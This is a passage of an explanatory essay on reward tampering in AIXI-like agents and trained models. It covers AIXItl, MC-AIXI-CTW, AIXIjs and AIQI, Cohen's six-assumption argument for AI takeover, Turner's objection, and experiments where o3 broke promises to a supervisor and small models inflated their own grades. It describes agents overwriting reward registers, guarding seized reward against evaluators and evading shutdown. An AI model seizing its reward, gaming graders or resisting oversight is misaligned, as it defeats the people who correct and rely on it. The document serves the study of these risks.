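Accepting near-optimal actions does little to prevent reward seizure. If overwriting the register is worth 9,000 and cleaning is worth 166, an agent that must come within 0.01 of the best value cannot choose to keep cleaning forever. Near-optimal AIXI, like reflective AIXI, is limit-computable, which means that a program can compute its actions by making successive guesses that eventually settle. Limit-computability does not bound how long the guesses take to settle, so a program that has to act on time needs stricter limits on its computation.

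### AIXItl

In his 2003 text, Hutter defines AIXItl, which considers only programs at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the reward it will collect. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. In each cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest rating.

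The proof search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs, and each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> · t steps. If l is 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary text, and t is a billion steps per program, choosing one action would take about 10<sup>39</sup> steps. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to do this.

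AIXItl could seize control of its reward if its limits were large enough. Some program of l bits would have to contain a good enough model of the register and a plan for overwriting it, and a short enough proof would have to guarantee the program's rating. If AIXItl finds no such proof, it ignores the program, however good the plan. AIXItl also explores only when its programs predict that exploring will increase reward, so it could share AIXI's reluctance to explore.

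Like AIXI, AIXItl keeps the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment. The LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* objects that if AIXItl's output channel were connected to its own source code, the result would no longer be AIXItl. One response is that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would then probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The reward register is easier to tamper with because it is on the environment's side of the boundary.

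### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. The program, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's exact planning with random simulation ("Monte Carlo") and its class of all computable worlds with context trees ("context tree weighting").

Exact planning is too slow because the number of possible futures grows exponentially. With four actions and eight possible percepts, there are about 10<sup>18</sup> futures of 12 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred or thousand of them. In each simulation it chooses actions, draws percepts from its model, and adds up the rewards. It simulates promising actions more often, but also returns to those it has tried less, in case their early results were unlucky. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge to the exact values for its model and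 horizon.

The model treats the history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept bit from the bits just before it. A context is a recent pattern of bits, such as "the last action was 1". For each context, the program counts how many zeros and ones followed. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another one as

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The program doesn't know in advance how much context matters, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. If P<sub>n</sub> is the probability that the estimator above gives to all the bits that followed context n, the averaged probability is

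$$W_n=\tfrac12\,P_n+\tfrac12\,W_{n0}\,W_{n1}$$

where n0 and n1 are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, W<sub>n</sub> is just P<sub>n</sub>. This rule gives smaller trees more weight, much as the Solomonoff prior favors shorter programs. The number of trees grows roughly as 2 to the power 2<sup>D</sup>, but the program can update the whole average in time proportional to D.

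*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same program, states that this approach can largely preserve AIXI's generality. This is fair in that the same program can learn many different games without being told the rules. But the program's hypotheses are only statements about which bits tend to follow which, and can't describe a world with objects, people or wires.

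Veness and colleagues tested the program on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its surroundings. In Pacman it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Kim and Lee later reran the program on three of the games, mostly with the original settings.

| Game | Horizon | Longest context | Simulations per action |
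|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 4 steps | 32 bits | 200 |
| Kuhn poker, with a three-card deck | 2 steps | 42 bits | 200 |
| Finding a goal in a 4 × 4 grid | 12 steps | 96 bits | 40 (reduced) |

### How a context tree can learn to tamper

A context tree can't represent the reward as a register, but it can still learn that a tampering action is followed by high reward. Suppose the house robot has only two actions, cleaning and overwriting, and that overwriting sets the register to 1 for the next percept only. The robot cleans ten times and receives a reward of 0 each time, then overwrites five times and receives a reward of 1 each time.

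A tree that ignores the last action can only model these rewards as an irregular mix of zeros and ones. A tree that distinguishes the two actions gives the sequence a probability about 3,000 times as high, so the program relies almost entirely on this second tree. It predicts a reward of 1 with probability 5.5/6, or 92%, after overwriting and 0.5/11, or 5%, after cleaning. Given these predictions, the planner chooses to overwrite.

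The program has stored two pairs of counts. These counts would be the same if the action pulled a lever that the designers had installed as a legitimate source of reward. The program never represents where its reward comes from, so it has neither a distal nor a proximal hypothesis. A designer who searched the model for a description of the register would find none, even though the robot tampers at every opportunity.

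The same counts determine whether the robot tries an action it has never taken, such as overwriting. After ten unrewarded minutes of cleaning, the two trees are equally probable. The tree that distinguishes the actions gives overwriting a 50% chance of reward, and the other tree gives it 5%. The average is 27%, compared with 5% for cleaning, so the robot tries overwriting at once. If cleaning had been rewarded all ten times, the chance of reward would be 95% for cleaning and 73% for overwriting, and a robot with a short horizon would keep cleaning unless it acted at random. Veness and colleagues' program did act at random during training. In Kim and Lee's reruns, it began by choosing at least 99% of its actions at random, so it would soon try any tampering that took a single action.

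Longer plans would be harder for such a program. AIXI could infer from what it knows about cameras that holding up a slip of paper might work, without having tried it. The context tree has no such knowledge, so the program generally has to discover each new way of tampering by chance. If each minute of the robot's history takes eight bits, a context of 96 bits covers only the last 12 minutes. The camera might show the robot's progress in opening the register, which would make up for the short memory. But a planner with a horizon of 12 steps would still assign no benefit to starting a job that takes 1,000 minutes.

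The theorems about the program have a similar gap. Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions become accurate if the next percept depends, by an unchanging rule, only on a fixed number of recent cycles. If the program can also recover from every mistake, they expect its average reward to approach the best possible, given enough computation and a long enough horizon. These conditions could hold for tampering whose effects wear off. If such tampering yields more reward than cleaning, the result implies that a good enough version will learn to do it. A permanent seizure doesn't fit the conditions, because the robot could never return to its earlier situation.

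Defending a seized reward would also be hard to learn. The robot might discover that its reward disappears a few minutes after the evaluator comes into view, and that locking the door prevents this. But it would probably have to lose its reward several times first, and it couldn't do so if the evaluator removed its access after the first incident.

### The AIXIjs wireheading demonstration

*AIXIjs* is a program by John Aslanides that runs AIXI-like agents in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a survey based on the program, states that researchers had proved many theorems about this family of agents but had not studied their behavior in experiments. AIXIjs uses the same kind of planner as MC-AIXI-CTW but not its context trees, which would have taken too long to learn Aslanides's mazes. He instead gave the agents most of the relevant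 knowledge in advance.

The agent moves through a square grid and senses only whether each neighboring tile is a wall. In the standard version, each move gives a reward of −1, and the agent must find the one tile with a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 three times in four. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, the reward in every later percept is the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>.

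The agent planned six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the same enormous reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over another and did nothing useful. Aslanides illustrates this behavior with pictures of the run but gives no success rate or average reward.

Majha and colleagues, who repeated the demonstration, explain that the agent knows the whole maze from the start except for the dispenser's location. Its hypotheses are copies of the maze with the dispenser in different places, so they all include the blue tile and its effect. This explains why the agent changed course when the tile came within its horizon, without needing to try it first.

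The blue tile changes the environment rather than the agent, although Aslanides calls it a "self-modification" tile. In the published code of *AIXIjs*, the environment generates each percept and passes it to the agent, and the tile changes how the environment does this. The agent's model, planner and rule for adding up rewards stay the same. The agent would have behaved identically if the designers had called the tile a jackpot. The demonstration therefore confirms that an agent that maximizes its reward input doesn't distinguish a corrupted input from a genuine one. It doesn't show that an agent would discover the opportunity, or that it would defend its reward afterwards, since nothing in the maze can take the reward away.

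The size of the reward makes the result even less informative. One step after reaching the blue tile is worth more than 100 trillion steps at the dispenser. An agent that gave the tile a one-in-a-trillion chance of working would still expect about 10,000 per step from it. If the tile instead fixed the reward at the dispenser's maximum of 100, starting on arrival, an agent on the dispenser would ignore any tile more than two steps away. Over the next six steps, it would expect about 450 from staying, about 499 from going to a tile two steps away, and about 398 from going to one three steps away.

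Majha and colleagues tried grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 and built three more versions of the tile. One changes the function that assigns rewards to states. The other two apply when reward depends on observations, and make the agent see the most rewarding kind of tile wherever it goes. Their agents used each kind of tile. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to do so, while agents with a long enough horizon did so consistently. They also describe an agent that edits its own stored beliefs, or the procedure that updates them, but they didn't simulate this.

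Limited simulation helps explain the missed opportunities. With five possible actions, there are 15,625 sequences of six moves. If only one of them reached the tile, 600 random simulations, the usual number in AIXIjs, would have about a 4% chance of finding it. The chance rises quickly as the agent gets closer to the tile. In another of Aslanides's tests, an agent could take a reward of 4 at every step or go without reward for several steps and then receive 1,000. It chose the larger reward only if it planned at least six steps ahead. A short-sighted planner would likewise miss tampering that needs long preparation.

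Another AIXIjs demonstration gives the agent a dogmatic prior, which makes it nearly certain that the tiles next to it are traps. The agent never leaves its corner, although the maze contains no traps. Aslanides also built a model in which the agent doesn't know the maze at first and treats each tile as empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. This model has no category for a tile that changes the rewards everywhere else, so an agent using it couldn't plan to use the blue tile to change them.

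The software doesn't always behave as the theory predicts. In one comparison, agents that seek improbable observations collected more reward than the reward maximizer. All of them had the same prior and horizon, so in theory the reward maximizer should have done at least as well on average. Giving its planner more simulations didn't help, and Aslanides couldn't explain the result.

### AIQI

AIXItl, MC-AIXI-CTW and the AIXIjs agents all compare possible futures in some way. Kim and Lee's AIQI skips this step and directly predicts each action's return, the discounted sum of rewards over the next H steps.

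AIQI can't observe the return of an action until H steps later, so a single predictor would have to wait for that return before making its next prediction. AIQI therefore rotates through at least H separate predictors, so that the return each one needs to learn from is known by its next turn. The computable version, AIQI-CTW, uses context trees as predictors and rounds returns to 9 or 13 levels.

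The theoretical version of AIQI can consider predictors of any complexity, including one that calculates the return by simulating the evaluator, the wire and the register, but AIQI-CTW can't. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it can learn that an action leads to high reward without representing why. But it doesn't predict what its camera will show after the action, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, so an inspector would have less to examine in its predictions.

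Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from a record of someone else's behavior, even in cases where AIXI would succeed. Suppose that engineers steer the house robot through 100 equipment tests, opening the cover of the reward register each time. In 95 tests they close it again, and in five they set the register to 1 for the next ten minutes. On average, opening the cover was followed by a total reward of 0.5. If cleaning brought a total of 1 over the same period, AIQI would prefer to clean. AIXI could combine the two steps it had observed, opening the cover and setting the register, and expect a total of about 10.

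Once AIQI acts for itself, it can correct this mistake if its random actions happen to complete the sequence. In Kim and Lee's experiments, AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps. It first chose 99.9% of its actions at random, and this share fell to a minimum of 1% after about 46,000 steps. With four actions to choose from, it would try each one more than 2,000 times. Random choices alone would produce a particular sequence of five actions about twice, and a particular sequence of ten with a probability of about 0.1%. The experiments used the same three games as the reruns of MC-AIXI-CTW, none of which offers a way to tamper with the reward.

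Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI. If Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random, the proof that it learns to act well no longer needs the assumption that it is "sensible off-policy", but its shortfall then stays below a chosen level instead of shrinking to zero. The proof still requires the agent's hypotheses to include a correct description of its own behavior. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle, which no real program has, to meet the same kind of requirement for AIQI.

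## Which properties of the ideal agent a buildable learner keeps

Programs that approximate AIXI keep only some of its properties, and most learning systems in use were never meant to approximate it. Whether the seizure argument applies to any of these systems depends on which of AIXI's properties the argument uses. Some of those properties require unlimited computation and a universal class of hypotheses, but a much weaker agent could have the others.

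### The properties one by one

| Property | Where AIXI gets it | What a bounded learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions for their expected future reward | Its action rule | A planner that adds up predicted rewards, or a trained policy that has come to aim at reward |
| Reward that keeps arriving | Its percepts, which always include a reward | Designers who go on sending rewards while the agent works |
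| Hypotheses that include the reward mechanism | The class of all computable worlds | A model of sensors, computers and evaluators |
| Willingness to test those hypotheses | Not guaranteed | Random exploration, or an understanding of what a test is worth |
| A long horizon | A setting that its designer chooses | Plans or learned habits that connect present actions with distant rewards |
| Enough capability to overcome opposition | Unlimited computation, if winning is possible at all | Better planning than the people and systems that oppose it |

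Only the range of hypotheses and the ability to outplan opponents depend on AIXI's idealization. AIXI may even experiment less than a weak learner that sometimes acts at random, because an unlucky choice of universal machine can give it the kind of dogmatic prior described in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

MC-AIXI-CTW plans for future reward as AIXI does, but many other systems have no planner. Their designers train a network to turn situations directly into actions, and researchers disagree about whether such a network acts for the sake of reward.

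Developers can choose whether an agent keeps receiving rewards. Cohen told Hear This Idea that people talking to ChatGPT could not enter rewards on the fly, so its rewards must have come from the developers during training. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he considers an agent that knows it will see no more rewards and maximizes the reward it would have received. It has no reason to test the proximal hypothesis against the distal one, because nothing it could observe would show which is true. If it gives both hypotheses substantial weight, it pursues both goals at once. In the magic-box example, it would put a slip of paper in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to guarding the paper and to raising the number on the box. Cutting off the rewards removes the incentive to experiment but leaves some incentive to tamper. Cohen lists this among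 the potentially safe approaches, but expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

A bounded planner needs a fairly detailed model to recognize an opportunity like the slip of paper. Cohen points out that designers can also use such a model to detect that the agent plans to tamper. If they never send a reward above 0.9 and the model predicts a long run of 1s, the agent probably expects to control its reward, and they could shut it down. They could not safely train the agent to avoid such predictions, because it might learn to tamper and give itself exactly 0.9.

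A learner can tamper with its reward without a model of the reward mechanism if tampering takes a single action, as the context-tree example showed. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained small networks to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three artificial needs, which started at 0.5 and grew over time. Exploring, picking things up and opening doors reduced them. Any fall in the sum of the needs' squares was added to the agent's reward, and any rise was subtracted, so the needs could add at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per episode. In some runs, the agent could also reset all three needs to zero with one action. Only 2 of 80 agents with the reset action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

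An ideal planner would still have done the task. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal was worth more than 0.75, and the best plan used the reset once or twice on the way. The trained policies instead stayed close to random. The reset therefore seems to have disrupted their learning more than it gave them a new goal. When Metoyer penalized the agents 0.1 for each reset, they learned the task in every run.

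### Why a long horizon can discourage a weak agent

Horizon and capability have to be considered together. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step honestly or 1 per step by tampering openly, and that people permanently shut it down once they notice. If they have a 1% chance of noticing at each step, tampering earns about 100 in total on average.

| Steps the agent counts | Honest work | Tampering | Choice |
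|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.6 | Tamper |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | Work honestly |

The far-sighted agent would tamper only if it could reduce the risk to less than about one in 6,300 per step. In the interview, Cohen made a similar point about agents that are only somewhat advanced. An agent that cannot take over the world gets shut off if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering is a poor way for it to maximize long-term reward. For the same reason, he thinks hacking a memory cell would not be enough for an agent with a long horizon, because it would also have to stop people from changing the cell back.

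A short horizon removes most of the reason to secure lasting control, but designers have to enforce that horizon. Cohen warns that an agent that cares only about the current hour might try to stop the clock that marks the hour's end. Designers would therefore have to consider how long the agent would need to break the clock, which could be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

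### Cohen's six assumptions

Cohen's general argument replaces AIXI with "sufficiently advanced" agents, by which he means agents capable of taking over the world. These agents plan over the long term in an environment they have to learn about. He argues that catastrophe follows from six assumptions, and for each one he estimates the chance that it fails for at least a certain share of the agents.

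| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | At least 5% | 10% |
| 2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them | At least 40%, 80%, 90% | 40%, 10%, 5% |
| 3. It is unlikely to have a large bias against the proximal hypothesis | At least 35%, 75%, 90% | 25%, 10%, 3% |
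| 4. Testing the proximal hypothesis against the distal one costs it little | At least 30%, 70%, 90% | 30%, 10%, 3% |
| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that theory does not rule out | At least 10% | 15% |
| 6. It is likely to beat a weaker agent in any contest that it can win | At least 1% | 5% |

For example, Cohen gives a 10% chance that the fourth assumption fails for at least 70% of these agents. All the figures apply only if at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the assumptions.

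Cohen defends the first assumption by arguing that an agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out why a patient is depressed. He considers the second assumption the most likely to fail for a large share of agents, because some existing methods could lead to agents that don't satisfy it. A language model first learns to imitate human text, which Cohen thinks gives it no incentive to seize power. When developers then train it on rewards, they may penalize it for straying far from the imitator. Cohen thinks this penalty might keep the model safe if developers apply it very carefully. But he notes that OpenAI tuned the penalty for performance, and he expects developers to rely on it less as reinforcement learning improves.

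Short horizons could make the fourth assumption fail, because a test would use up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. The fifth could fail in a sealed room like BoMAI's, but Cohen doubts that many developers would build one unless a law required it.

The sixth assumption follows almost directly from Cohen's definition of "sufficiently advanced". Its main weakness is that people might have other AI systems on their side. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would not count on them. He argued that if those systems are also reward maximizers, the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes that the other systems have the same motive as the agent they are supposed to stop.

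A single agent for which all six assumptions hold would be enough for a catastrophe, so it helps little if an assumption fails for 90% of agents. Cohen puts the chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent at 10%. He adds the chances of the other ways to survive: 20% for effective laws, 28% for a smaller group stopping dangerous AI by itself, and 3% for nobody being careless. The total is 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe.

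These figures are deliberately optimistic, and adding them as if the routes never overlapped raises the estimated chance of survival further. But they are his personal judgments, published in an entry for a prize competition, and the total does not allow for a mistake in the argument itself. If the six assumptions could all hold without leading to catastrophe, the 39% would be too high.

### The objection that trained agents do not pursue reward

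The six assumptions include no explicit statement that the agent tries to maximize reward. AIXI does this by definition, but Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that systems trained with rewards generally do not. The hosts of Hear This Idea raised his claim with Cohen, phrasing it as "reward is not the optimization target".

The objection begins with what reward does during training. A simple training method called REINFORCE changes a network's parameters θ after each action by

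$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h) is the probability that the network gives to action a after history h, r is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and α sets the size of the change. If the reward was above average, the network becomes more likely to take that action in similar situations. The reward r appears in the rule that changes the network, but it need not appear in the computation that chooses the network's next action. AIXI, by contrast, adds up predicted rewards every time it acts.

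Suppose designers train the house robot this way and reward it for wiping greasy counters. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the wiping, perhaps "grease there, so wipe it". If the robot later learns that a register holds its reward, it may have no motive to overwrite the register, because training has never reinforced a decision to do that. If it also understands how its training works and cares about clean counters, it has a reason to leave the register alone, because it can foresee that rewards from a rigged register would strengthen the habit of rigging and that it would stop cleaning. People refuse addictive drugs for much the same reason, even when they believe the drugs would feel wonderful.

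Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanied reward, such as clean counters. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learner converges to the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to try every action often enough, which no real robot could survive. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

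### Tasks in which the agent has to discover what brings reward

In his essay, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. He asks what competent play could look like on the first attempt, other than testing ideas about where reward comes from.

Suppose that in each new game either coins or gems score a point, with equal probability, and the agent can collect only one object per attempt. An agent that ignores the score averages 25 points over 50 attempts. An agent that checks the score after its first attempt and then always collects the right object averages 49.5. Training would strongly favor the second agent, which treats the score as evidence of what it should pursue. Cohen expects an agent that learned this strategy in games to at least consider it elsewhere, and to find that it works there too.

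Cohen also thinks part of the disagreement is about wording. Others say that a chess program just wants to win, while he would say that it believes reward comes only from winning. Both descriptions fit an agent that is certain of the distal hypothesis, but he thinks an agent would need an enormous built-in bias to be that certain.

He finds the comparison with evolution weak because evolution is a slow and crude optimizer that learns only from what actually happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. He is also unimpressed by the point that people don't maximize the reward signals in their brains, since many human desires are innate. His critics answer that their account of the brain already includes innate reward circuits.

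The critics' more important reply is that the video games show only that a good player has to read the score. Someone who plays to win also uses the score to find out what counts as winning, but would not feel successful after hacking the score display. Cohen regards the deeper motive as irrelevant if the agent deliberately maximizes the reward it observes. But the motive matters once the agent can change the display, because the agent would change it if it wanted points but not if it wanted to win.

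If neither agent could reach the display during training, both would have earned the same rewards, which leaves the same tie as between the proximal and distal hypotheses. AIXI breaks the tie by program length, but in a trained network the outcome depends on what the network already represents and how it generalizes, and no theorem establishes which agent training will produce. If the agent could reach the display during training and gained reward by changing it, training would directly reinforce the tampering.

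Turner now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models are trained on text about reward before they are trained with rewards, so reward training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still does not expect ordinary training to produce an agent that puts reward above everything else.

Even if Turner is right, people could lose control of the reward process, because a robot that cares only about clean counters might take over the register to stop later training from changing its goal.

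### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments give good evidence that trained models will game a grade and alter the measurement that produces it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow what they believe a grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. They ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training.

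| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In a separate test of coding style, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. These results are evidence against the view that reward shapes a model's behavior without the model ever aiming at reward. But Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

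*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested what happens when models can set their reward measurement directly. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, doing simple arithmetic and summarizing news articles. When Llama's own grade served as its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, quality was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the inflation may have been ordinary overconfidence. Such tampering doesn't require a long horizon. If honest work earns at most 0.2, a model gains at least 0.8 in every round by giving itself a 1, however little it cares about later rounds.

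None of these experiments tested whether a model would secure lasting control of its reward. The self-grading models could set their reward in every round and faced no opposition, so they had no need to defend that ability. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process only as something a reward-seeking model might attempt "in the limit".
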